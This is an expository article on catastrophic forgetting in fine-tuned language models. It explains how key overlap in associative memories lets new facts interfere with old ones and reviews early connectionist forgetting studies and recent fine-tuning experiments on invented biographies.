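# A one-hidden-layer associative memory as a toy model of forgetting in fine-tuned language models

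## Facts as key-value pairs, and what it means to overwrite one

An associative memory returns a stored value when given the matching key. For example, the key might be a person's name and the value the university where that person studied. Researchers use very small associative memories, often just one or two matrices of trained numbers, as toy models of how large language models store and lose facts.

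Catastrophic forgetting is the severe damage that training on new data can do to what a network learned earlier. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from 1989 onwards. In language models it occurs during fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on new data, usually at a lower learning rate (the number that sets how far each training step moves the weights). A common remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples into the fine-tuning data.

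Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, fine-tuned a language model on new fictional people and saw its performance on those it had already learned collapse within a few hundred steps. They then saw much the same pattern in a toy network with one hidden layer, and concluded that new key-value pairs corrupt old ones. To judge that explanation, we need to know how a weight matrix stores a key-value pair and what it could mean to corrupt one.

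### Keys, values and scores

One of the invented people in the dataset is James Frida Zhu, who studied at Erasmus University in Rotterdam. No fact in the dataset follows from any other, so a model can recall Zhu's university only if it has stored the pair of name and university.

An associative memory represents the name as a key, which is a vector of d numbers, and each possible university as an answer vector. The memory turns the key into an output vector, then scores each university by taking the inner product of the output vector and that university's answer vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). It returns the university with the highest score.

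Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

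Zucchet and colleagues compare a model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss from predicting each answer at its overall frequency without using any information about the individual. They draw universities from a list of 200. If all are equally likely, the baseline prediction assigns each a probability of 1/200, giving a loss of ln 200, about 5.3. A lower loss requires some information about particular people. A model's loss can also exceed the baseline if it assigns high probability to wrong answers.

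### Why feed-forward layers count as memories

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text, for instance gathering the parts of a name at its last word. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the hidden layer. The function is often ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

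Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out how closely this resembles a lookup. They write the layer as

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where f is the nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key, the activation of a hidden unit measures how well the input matches that key, and the corresponding row of V joins the output in that proportion. Since feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, there is plenty of room for facts in them.

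The evidence was better for the keys than for the values. Geva and colleagues collected the 25 text passages that most activated each of 160 hidden units in a 16-layer model, and graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every unit. But the top word of a unit's value vector matched the actual next word of its strongest passage for at most 3.5% of units in any layer, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. In at least about 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every unit in it, so a stored fact rarely seems to be one hidden unit.

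Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole second matrix as one linear memory rather than unit by unit, an idea they credit to Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. The key is the full pattern of hidden activations. To find where recall happens, they ran GPT-2 XL on prompts about subjects such as the Space Needle, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then restored one internal component at a time to its clean value. Averaged over 1,000 facts, restoring a feed-forward output at the last token of the name (tokens are the words and word pieces a model reads) raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then changed a single matrix to give a subject a new answer, and the edited model produced that answer in 99.8% of tests. This shows that a fact can be written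 into such a layer, but it doesn't quite show that training had put the original there.

The view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories is still an interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one among others. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an alternative in which each subject's vector already contains all of the subject's attributes in superposition, and the feed-forward layer only decodes the one needed to answer the question. Most of the facts in such a network would be stored in the subject vectors.

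### What one training step writes

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix,

W = Σ u kᵀ

with one term for each stored fact, where k is the fact's key and u its answer vector. The product u kᵀ is an outer product, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of k. Multiply this grid by some key q and the result is u scaled by k · q, the inner product of the two keys. Call that number the key overlap. For keys of length one it is the cosine of the angle between them.

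A query with a stored key returns the right answer vector at full strength, plus every other stored answer in proportion to its key's overlap with the query. If the keys are all at right angles to each other, the other answers contribute nothing. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study this memory with random keys and answers, and note that one step of gradient descent produces it if the loss is minus the sum of the right answers' scores.

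Fine-tuning writes into the same matrix. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, work out what a step on one new fact does under the usual softmax and cross-entropy. The derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the probability the model gives that answer, minus one if the answer is correct. The score itself is uᵀ W k, and its derivative with respect to W is the outer product u kᵀ. Multiply the two, add up over all answers, reverse the sign and scale by the learning rate η. The change in the matrix is

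ΔW = η (u_correct − ū) k_newᵀ

where ū is the predicted mix, the average of all answer vectors weighted by their current probabilities. This is again a single outer product, or in the language of linear algebra a rank-one matrix. The new fact arrives in the same form as the old ones.

What happens to an old fact? Apply ΔW to the old key, and the score of any answer y changes by

η × [u_y · (u_correct − ū)] × (k_new · k_old).

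The new answer and the model's current error on it determine the size of the disturbance. The old fact enters this formula only through the last factor, the key overlap, which determines how much of the disturbance reaches it. This disturbance is usually called interference.

The algebra also applies more generally. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a key-value system over its training examples. Kaplan and colleagues simplify by assuming a small learning rate and fixed keys. In a real transformer, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the keys change too.

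An example with two universities is enough to show how a fact can be lost. Rotterdam has the answer vector (1, 0) and Kyoto has (0, 1), so the answers do not interfere with each other. The memory holds only one fact, which links Zhu to Rotterdam, and Zhu's key is (1, 0). At that key, Rotterdam scores 1 and Kyoto scores 0.

We add a new person who studied in Kyoto, with key (0.6, 0.8). This key has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its overlap with Zhu's key is 0.6. We first let the memory store the new pair at full strength, ignoring the predicted mix. Kyoto's score at Zhu's key rises to 0.6. Rotterdam still scores higher, but its margin, the gap between the right answer and the best competitor, shrinks from 1 to 0.4. If we then add a second Kyoto graduate with key (0.6, −0.8), which has the same overlap with Zhu's key, Kyoto scores 1.2 there and the memory returns the wrong university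 for Zhu. Neither addition would cause this error alone. The memory correctly returns Kyoto for both new people, with scores of 0.72 for Kyoto and 0.6 for Rotterdam.

A real gradient step does include the predicted mix, and here that makes matters worse. Before any training on the first newcomer, the memory already gives that person a 65% probability of Rotterdam, purely because the key resembles Zhu's. The step has to push Rotterdam down as well as Kyoto up, and both pushes leak to Zhu. With a learning rate of 1 (very large, but it keeps the arithmetic short) the scores at Zhu's key are these:

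| New facts learned | Full-strength write: Rotterdam | Full-strength write: Kyoto | Gradient step: Rotterdam | Gradient step: Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Two | 1 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Meng and colleagues' edit is also a rank-one change, but it replaces the new key with a version corrected using the keys that the layer typically receives from Wikipedia text. This correction, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, keeps the change small for those other keys.

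### How much random keys overlap

An overlap of 0.6 is high for unrelated keys. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely.

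That comes to 0.125 for d = 64, the dimension of the keys in the toy network of Zucchet and colleagues, and about 0.044 for d = 512, the width of the vectors passed between layers in their language model.

If each overlap is 0.125, Kyoto would outscore Rotterdam at Zhu's key only after the memory stored nine full-strength facts about Kyoto graduates, all with positive overlaps. Random overlaps are negative half the time and partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only as the square root of the number of new facts. Each new fact with a random key therefore interferes only weakly, but the interference never quite reaches zero, because 64 dimensions can hold only 64 keys at exact right angles to one another.

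A hidden layer can weaken this interference further. Nichani and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can, with suitable weights, act as a memory that raises each overlap to a power. Cubing reduces 0.6 to 0.216 and 0.125 to about 0.002. Two Kyoto graduates would then raise the wrong answer's score at Zhu's key to only 0.43, and the network would still recall the fact about Zhu correctly. However, their theorem covers storing one fixed set of facts and doesn't guarantee anything for a network that goes on to learn new ones.

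### Erased or outscored

In the full-strength version of the example, Rotterdam's score at Zhu's key is 1 both before and after the newcomers are added. The memory gives the wrong answer because Kyoto's score at that key rises above 1. Lowering every Kyoto score by 0.3 makes Rotterdam win again, by 1 to 0.9, though the memory then gets both newcomers wrong. This correction contains no information about Zhu, so Zhu's university must still have been stored.

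By contrast, a fact is erased when the weights no longer hold anything that separates its answer from the others, so that only retraining on that fact can bring it back. The gradient version of the example lies between the two. Rotterdam's score has dropped from 1 to 0.18, so the damage comes partly from the weakening of the stored association and partly from the rise in Kyoto's score.

The test is whether recall can return without new information about the lost fact. Palit and colleagues use "spurious forgetting", a term from a 2025 paper by Zheng and others, to mean a drop in recall that leaves the knowledge in place. One sign of it is that brief training on a few old examples restores recall of the other old facts. Those examples contain no information about the other facts, so the other facts must have survived in the weights.

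Accuracy cannot show whether a fact has been overwritten or is still stored but not recalled. Kaplan and colleagues count a fact as forgotten when a competing answer overtakes the correct one. This is a sensible definition of the behaviour, and they allow that some of the losses they measure may be failures of recall.

The loss can also be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right university a probability of 0.9 for half the old people and 0.00003 for the other half. Its average loss is about 5.3, the same as the no-knowledge baseline for 200 universities, although it still recalls the right university for half of them. Something similar happened in the language model of Zucchet and colleagues. During fine-tuning, its loss on the old people rose close to the baseline, but its accuracy on them stayed above zero.

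## Shallow networks that forgot paired associates, 1987 to 1998

Psychologists had to distinguish lost knowledge from hidden knowledge long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In the 1980s, many used small neural networks, known as connectionist models, to simulate human memory. They usually trained these networks on examples drawn at random, so the networks did not learn some items before others. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) instead taught a network its material in order, roughly as a school would, and found that it lost what it had learned first.

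### Sums and word lists

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe and repeat McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic version of this experiment. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and learned by backpropagation, which is gradient descent applied through several layers. McCloskey and Cohen first trained it on addition problems containing a 1 until every output was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set, and then on problems containing a 2. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second, and to 30% after two.

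The replication used 16 problems in each set and averaged five runs. Accuracy on the ones problems fell to 54% after one pass through the twos problems and to 18% after five passes. The scoring was lenient, since an output counted as correct if it resembled the right answer more than any other.

The way the network encoded numbers made interference likely. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, and consecutive digits shared two of the three. The plus sign added one more unit, so 1+3 and 2+3 shared six of their seven active units, a key overlap of 0.86 (compared with the 0.125 typical of random keys in 64 dimensions). Every problem in the ones set overlapped this much with a problem in the twos set that had a different answer.

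McCloskey and Cohen also simulated an experiment on people that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959. According to McLaren's *APECS* (1993), the participants learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they recalled all of them. They then learned a second list, with new adjectives for the same syllables, to over 90% accuracy. When asked for the first list, they still recalled about half of it. Control groups suggested that time alone did not explain the loss.

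McCloskey and Cohen gave the network a syllable and a signal for which list was in use. If it had learned "regal" for "dax" in the first list and then "keen" for "dax" in the second, it produced "keen" even when the signal indicated the first list. Even minimal training on the second list erased nearly all of what the network had learned from the first, whether each word had its own unit or was spread over several.

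The same network learned both lists perfectly when training alternated between them, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the forgetting. A set of weights that held both lists existed, but training on the second list alone did not reach it. Hetherington and Seidenberg also tried 13, 25 and 50 hidden units in their arithmetic network and got much the same results.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, extended the problem to recognition, where the task is to judge whether an item has appeared before. He trained encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output, on items one after another and then tested what they retained. The networks soon forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more study, discrimination between old and new items either got worse or rose and then fell. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist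 networks*, notes that Ratcliff found the forgetting across several types of network and sizes of input. He credits Ratcliff's paper and McCloskey and Cohen's with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought recognition experiments were a poor guide to ordinary learning because the items are unrelated, come in strict sequence, and leave little time for rehearsal. That is a fair point about children learning arithmetic, but it is less reassuring for language models, since fine-tuning on a batch of unrelated new people has the same features.

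### Savings

Hetherington and Seidenberg tested whether the network had lost the ones addition facts or could just no longer produce them. They borrowed a method that Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on human memory in 1885. If some trace of a forgotten item survives, relearning it should take less work than learning a comparable new item, and the difference is called savings.

The network trained on the ones for 40 passes, on the twos for another 40, and then on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. Over the first 25 passes on the mixture, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. In a control network trained on the mixture from the start, the two sets were equally easy, so the advantage of the ones must have come from their earlier training.

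Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes of retraining and to 97.5% in five. The network did about equally well on the threes over those first five passes, and savings appeared only over the longer run. Most of the early speed therefore probably reflects how quickly this network learned any small set of sums. The test shows that some of the earlier learning survived, but not that the old answers were nearly intact.

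A second demonstration has a similar weakness. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words and gave it 20 extra trials on "pint", which made its pronunciation of "tint" worse. Two trials on "tint" then brought the error below its original level. But those trials supplied the right pronunciation, so they would have helped even if the network had kept nothing. Items that recovered without being retrained would be stronger evidence that the network had kept what it learned.

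### Old pairs that recovered without retraining

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, had already found such evidence two years before the dispute over arithmetic. Their network had 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. It learned 100 random pairs of ten-bit patterns perfectly over 1,300 passes. They then trained it on five new random pairs for 400 passes, without rehearsing the old ones, and recall of the old pairs got worse. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 improved almost as much in the early stages. This held even when they retrained only ten pairs.

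Each connection in this network had two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero. The fast weights were meant to restore old memories by temporarily cancelling the damage from new learning, then fade and leave the new memories unharmed. The recovery does not depend on having two kinds of weight, because the analysis applies equally to ordinary weights.

Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that each pair is spread over many connections, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. They worked out the size of the effect for a network with no hidden layer and one linear output. Suppose random noise n is added to weights that had stored two pairs perfectly, with keys k_A and k_B of length one. The errors on the two pairs are then n · k_A and n · k_B. A gradient step on the first pair changes the output for the second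 by an amount proportional to

−(n · k_A) × (k_A · k_B).

Whether this helps the second pair depends on whether the change opposes its error. Averaged over the noise, the product of the two errors is proportional to k_A · k_B. The overlap therefore enters twice, and the benefit to the second pair, as a fraction of what direct retraining on it would bring, is on average

(k_A · k_B)².

The overlap that lets new facts damage old ones also lets old facts repair each other. A new fact can help or harm an old one, because the overlap can be positive or negative, but the repair depends on the square of the overlap, so it is never negative on average.

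For keys made of random zeros and ones, the typical overlap is 0.5 and the benefit is 0.25. If 50 of 100 pairs are retrained, an untouched pair initially improves by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, and a retrained pair by 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25. The untouched pair therefore improves 94% as much, which agreed well with their simulations of networks without hidden units. With ten retrained pairs, the formula gives 77%.

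When keys are centred on zero, retraining one pair barely improves another, because the squared overlap of two random keys in 64 dimensions averages only 1/64. These small improvements still add up. If 32 of 64 stored pairs are retrained, each of the others improves about a third as much as a retrained one. Hinton and Plaut point out that a larger network can store more pairs, so the effect need not vanish with size if the retrained fraction stays the same. It does shrink as retraining continues. The derivation also assumes random damage, but the damage from learning five particular new pairs isn't random, so the formula is only a guide to their own experiment.

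The untouched pairs might also improve because retraining teaches the network something that applies to all the pairs, in which case they would improve even if the network had never learned them. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated this effect, generalisation, from true recovery, which requires the original learning. They found recovery without generalisation in networks with hidden units, but not in networks without them. This is a slight problem for a theory worked out without a hidden layer. But they also tracked the full set of weights through training and found support for the theory, since the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning.

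Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, claimed that training on an unrelated set of associations can usually improve imperfect recall of an old set. They attributed this effect to the large number of weights, so they expected it in any type of network.

Some simple geometry makes the claim plausible. Picture the old solution as a point in the space of all possible weights, with the damaged network a distance r away from it in a random direction. New learning moves the weights in a straight line towards a new solution, which lies a distance b from the old one. In a space of many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the three points form a right-angled triangle with the old solution at the right angle. The path from the damaged weights to the new solution is the long side of this triangle, and at first it runs closer to the old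 solution. Its nearest approach is

rb / √(r² + b²).

The distance to the old solution falls by 29% before rising again if b equals r, but by only 5% if b is three times r. The weights end at distance b, so in this picture the recovery is temporary and often small. It also requires the network to be damaged before the new training begins, so it doesn't explain the 2026 experiments of Palit and colleagues, in which a single run of new training first hid the old facts and then partly restored them.

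### Keeping hidden patterns apart

Robert French attributed catastrophic forgetting to overlap between hidden representations, the patterns of activity that different inputs produce in the hidden layer. This is the same as overlap between keys in a linear memory, with the hidden patterns as the keys. Hidden units in these early networks typically took values between 0 and 1, so most pairs of patterns were far from orthogonal.

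The obvious remedy is to separate the patterns. French (1993) describes his method for this, prototype biasing, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. A separate network learns a prototype for each target output. Training then pulls the hidden pattern of a new item towards the prototype for its target, and pushes it away from the previous item's pattern by an amount that depends on how much the two targets differ. Each resulting pattern still used many units, but the patterns were well separated, and forgetting fell significantly.

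McLaren took separation further by changing the learning rule so that one hidden unit, or at most a few, handled each word pair and kept its output connections largely fixed afterwards. On the eight-pair lists, his network could then learn the second list and still produce every answer from the first to within 0.1 of its target. But the number of arbitrary pairs it can store depends on the number of hidden units.

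Separating hidden patterns can also harm generalisation, because their overlap makes a network treat similar inputs alike. In a lookup table, the extreme case, adding an entry never damages the others, but the table returns nothing for a key it does not contain. This may not matter for arbitrary facts, but a language model's layers also have to handle grammar and other regularities, where overlap is useful.

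French also reports Hetherington's proposal to train the network beforehand on many items of the same kind. Such training did not prevent forgetting in Zucchet and colleagues' language model, which had learned about many fictional people before fine-tuning.

### What another forgetting network can show

By 1990, researchers had shown that shallow networks trained in sequence forget sums, word lists and recognition items. We should therefore expect a similar network built in 2025 to forget too, whatever causes forgetting in language models, so its forgetting is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Hetherington and Seidenberg doubted that such demonstrations, including their own, could settle the question, and McCloskey argued in 1991 that simulating a behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

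A toy network is more informative when it also matches details that could easily have been different, such as the time course of forgetting. In the arithmetic network, nearly half the damage came in the first pass through the new problems. A rival explanation might instead predict a slow decline, or a collapse followed by recovery.

Hetherington and Seidenberg used replay, training a network in five overlapping stages that added harder sums while gradually phasing out the ones problems. Each new set caused a brief dip in performance on the ones problems, and the dips became smaller. After the last ones problem, they continued training for 35 passes (2,730 trials) on other sums, and the network still got 91% of the ones problems right. Almost any account of forgetting implies that some replay will help, so a toy model of fine-tuning should predict how much it helps and how long the protection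 lasts.

Varying the new data may be the most useful test. Barnes and Underwood's second list gave old cues new answers, and the twos addition problems closely resembled the ones. Fine-tuning on new people differs from both, because the names are new and no old person is given a different university. If key overlap causes the forgetting, making the new names less like the old ones should reduce it. If training on the new answers shifts every prediction towards them, changing the mix of universities should change the amount of forgetting even when the names stay the same.

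## The language-model experiment that the toy network was built to explain

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on data about new people, it lost the old facts, even though nothing in the new data contradicted them.

### Biographies of invented people

Zucchet and colleagues adapted a dataset that Allen-Zhu and Li built in 2023. By default it covers 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, major, company and current location. To write a biography, a program picks one sentence template for each attribute, fills in the person's details and shuffles the six sentences. One of the biographies of a person named Zhu might describe him as a native of Shanghai who has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo.

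Each attribute has 25 templates. For each person, the program reserves five for testing and uses the other 20 in training, and the split differs from person to person. The model has therefore seen the wording of a test sentence in other people's biographies, but never in this person's. With 20 templates for each of six sentences and 720 possible orders, one person has about 46 billion possible training biographies, so the model almost never reads the same text twice. It can do well on the test sentences only if it has learned the facts themselves.

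The name and attribute type always come before the answer, so predicting the next word after "James Frida Zhu received their education in" tests recall. The researchers could therefore measure recall throughout training without teaching the model a question-and-answer format. Attribute loss is the cross-entropy loss on the answer tokens, and attribute accuracy is the accuracy on those tokens.

The model was a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent its input tokens). Each feed-forward layer had 2,048 hidden units. Training ran for 16,000 steps with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The model was tiny and trained only on biographies, but Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that small models trained on such data store and use facts much as large ones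 do.

### When the facts enter the weights

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how often each answer occurs, which quickly brought its loss down to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss stayed there for a long time, then fell again as the model began to connect particular people with their attributes.

The plateau lasted longer when the model had more people to learn about. Zucchet and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that it ended after 0.43 × N^0.81 steps for N people, or roughly 3,400 steps for 64,000 people. The model therefore stores almost all its information about individuals in its weights during the last four-fifths of training.

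During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns that recall requires. An attention pattern records how strongly each position in the text draws on each other position. To show this, the researchers trained a fresh model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a partly trained one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the fresh model had no plateau. They argue that errors on an answer reach the name tokens efficiently only once attention connects the two, and that the feed-forward layers learn slowly until then.

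This helps fine-tuning, because the attention patterns already exist when the model first trains on a new person. One might therefore expect it to learn new facts easily.

### The collapse

Zucchet and colleagues generated between 1,000 and 16,000 new people and fine-tuned the model on their biographies alone, at a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Performance on the old people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, with the drop already visible after about a hundred. The model learned very little about the new people in that time. It learned about them with longer fine-tuning, but by then much of the drop in performance on the old people had already happened.

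The collapse was worse with more new people. Runs of the same length contain the same number of biographies regardless of how many people they describe, so the extra damage must come from the variety of people rather than the amount of training. The linear memory suggests one reason. Larger errors cause larger changes to its matrix, and with 1,000 people each person reappears sooner than with 16,000, so the errors and the changes shrink sooner. The researchers ran each setting only once, so small differences between the curves don't mean much.

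The loss on the old people rose to near the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero, so the model retained some information about them. A model that had learned only the overall frequencies would predict the right university about once in 200 attempts, and a clearly higher rate requires information about individuals.

Conversely, a model can fail every question about a fact while its probabilities still show a trace of it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts one after another into Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model, and then tested it on the first nineteen. When they trained each fact by repeating it in two fixed formats, the model answered only 1% of the questions correctly. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact, but a sentence stating the fact kept a median of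 69% of its original rise in log-probability. This is weaker evidence than a correct answer, because the sentence can remain likely for other reasons, such as the model still assigning a high probability to an invented name.

Accuracy on the earlier facts was much higher, at 46%, when O'Neill and colleagues instead trained every fact on 24 varied examples. Switching the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while changing how the model had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect. Repetitive training text can evidently cause a lot of forgetting, but it probably did not cause the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' model, because the new people's biographies varied in wording as much as the old ones did.

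### Replay

For the replay experiments, Zucchet and colleagues fixed the number of new people at 4,000 and mixed in biographies of the 64,000 old ones. They varied how often an old person appeared relative to a new one, using weights from 2 down to 1/32.

A weight of 1/32 sounds like a light sprinkling of old data. However, there were 16 times as many old people as new ones, so the overall shares look rather different:

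| Replay weight per old person | Share of training biographies about old people |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97% |
| 1 | 94% |
| 1/2 | 89% |
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1/8 | 67% |
| 1/16 | 50% |
| 1/32 | 33% |

In the condition with the least replay, a third of the training data was old, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few per cent would have been enough. That is what someone fine-tuning a large model would most like to know.

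Replay prevented most of the early fall in correct answers about the old people, although loss still rose early on. Accuracy on the old people stayed at roughly 94% or above in all the replay runs, but fell much further without replay. Zucchet and colleagues write in their main text that replay partly mitigates the initial collapse and helps the model restore damaged knowledge. In the figure caption, however, they write that it partly mitigates the final drop but not the initial decline. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. The figure shows loss on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 looks as large as a rise from 1 to 10.

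The content of the old data may matter as well as its quantity. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related experiment on four types of biographical facts. The baseline model trained on questions whose answers it already knew. Each variant trained on unknown facts in place of all the known facts of one type. The variants made more errors than the baseline, mainly on known facts of the replaced type, with some on the other types. A small set of entirely unknown facts of one type did more harm than a set of the same type that mixed known and unknown facts. Zucchet and colleagues' replay data covered all six attributes, which this evidence suggests is a favourable case for replay.

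### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the model handles people who were not in its training data. When predicting such a person's university, the model should follow the overall frequencies, which would give a loss equal to the no-knowledge baseline. They tested this on 16,000 such people. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on these people rose above the baseline, because it was making confident but wrong predictions, which they call hallucinations.

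Confidence in a wrong answer raises the loss. If the model gives one wrong university a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other 199, the right university gets a probability of about 0.00005, for a loss of 9.9. Giving all 200 the same probability would produce a loss of 5.3. The real model was less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, so its confidence partly distinguished the two groups, but it was still far too confident about the unfamiliar people.

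On their account, fine-tuning has to undo this overconfidence before the model can learn much about the new people. Undoing it takes many steps, and those steps damage the old knowledge. This fits the observation that the old facts collapse while the new ones are still mostly unlearned.

According to the formula for the linear memory, overconfidence in a wrong answer makes a single training step only moderately larger. Suppose there are 200 answer vectors, all of length one and at right angles to one another. If the model spreads its prediction for a stranger evenly over the answers, a training step pushes the right answer up at nearly full strength and pushes each wrong answer down by only about 1/200 as much. If the model is almost certain of one wrong answer, the step pushes that answer down about as hard as it pushes the right one up, and the combined push is about 1.4 times as long as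 when the prediction is even.

The direction of the push is probably more important. When a memory gives a confident answer for a newcomer, that answer most likely comes from people learned earlier whose keys overlap with the newcomer's. This overlap causes both the overconfidence and the interference. In the two-university example, the newcomer started with a 65% chance of Rotterdam because of a resemblance to Zhu, and correcting this also lowered Rotterdam's score for Zhu.

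Zucchet and colleagues suggest that if the model's memory is a linear key-value store, adding more people without adding hidden units crowds the keys together. This should make strangers harder to distinguish from known people and hallucinations more common. They leave this prediction for future work. Fine-tuning a model that had first learned to give flat predictions for strangers would also help test the overconfidence account. The current evidence for that account is mostly about timing, so it would be much stronger if the model's old facts survived the early steps.

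### Rare acquaintances and shifting groups

One control shows that further training does not always cause a collapse. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 were "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as everyone else. By the end of training, its accuracy was almost perfect on the celebrities but only about 50% on the other 120,000. When they then fine-tuned it on those 120,000 people alone, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 70%, while its accuracy on the celebrities stayed at about 99% or above.

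A gain of almost 20 points across 120,000 people with six attributes each is roughly 140,000 facts, whereas 4,000 new people bring only 24,000. The model also started out wrong about half the time on the people it was now studying, so it had many errors to correct. Neither learning many facts nor correcting many errors is therefore enough to cause the collapse, and something about entirely new people seems to matter.

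I'd be tempted to conclude that unfamiliar names are the culprit, but the control changes more than familiarity.

 

Each celebrity had appeared nearly three times as often in training as a person in the main experiment, so the model had learned the facts at risk better before fine-tuning. The other 120,000 people had also appeared in its earlier training, which probably made its wrong answers about them less confident than its wrong answers about new people. The control shows that fine-tuning on facts is not always destructive, but it can't separate the effect of new names from the effect of overconfidence.

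The model might also have kept the old facts but stopped retrieving them properly. Training on new people might have disturbed the attention patterns that carry a name to the place where the answer is needed. Zucchet and colleagues tracked these patterns on the old people's biographies while the model trained on 4,000 new people without replay, and found them very stable. They concluded that attention was mostly not the cause. However, attention layers also contain matrices that transform the information they move, and stable patterns don't show whether those matrices changed. The stable patterns led Zucchet and colleagues to suspect the feed-forward layers and build the toy network.

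They also ran experiments in which the training data kept changing. In one set, they divided 64,000 people into 4, 8 or 16 groups and trained on one group after another. In another, they alternated between two groups. New groups became easier to learn as training went on, probably because the attention patterns had improved. But the model also forgot old groups faster, and much faster than it learned new ones.

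Late in training, when the learning rate was small, performance on old groups sometimes dropped and then improved again without any replay. Zucchet and colleagues also saw this to some extent in the ordinary fine-tuning runs. The recovery is hard to explain if forgetting is simply overwriting, because the biographies of new people contain no information about where Zhu studied. But after too many changes of group, the old knowledge disappeared even at small learning rates.

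### Known facts in larger models

A year earlier, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had reported the damage in a large language model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions and answers. Nobody could list what the model had learned in its original training, so they inferred it by asking each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did, with two grades in between.

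The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its errors on facts it had known rose roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts it had learned. When the training data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test facts was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it continued until the model had fitted the data. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model. Zucchet and colleagues had more control because they used invented biographies, which let them decide exactly which facts their model had read and how often.

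Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the 2024 design in three open-weight models. They fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is written in, and tested on other highly known facts held out of training. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned them. When the researchers removed the unknown facts from the training data, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed stable.

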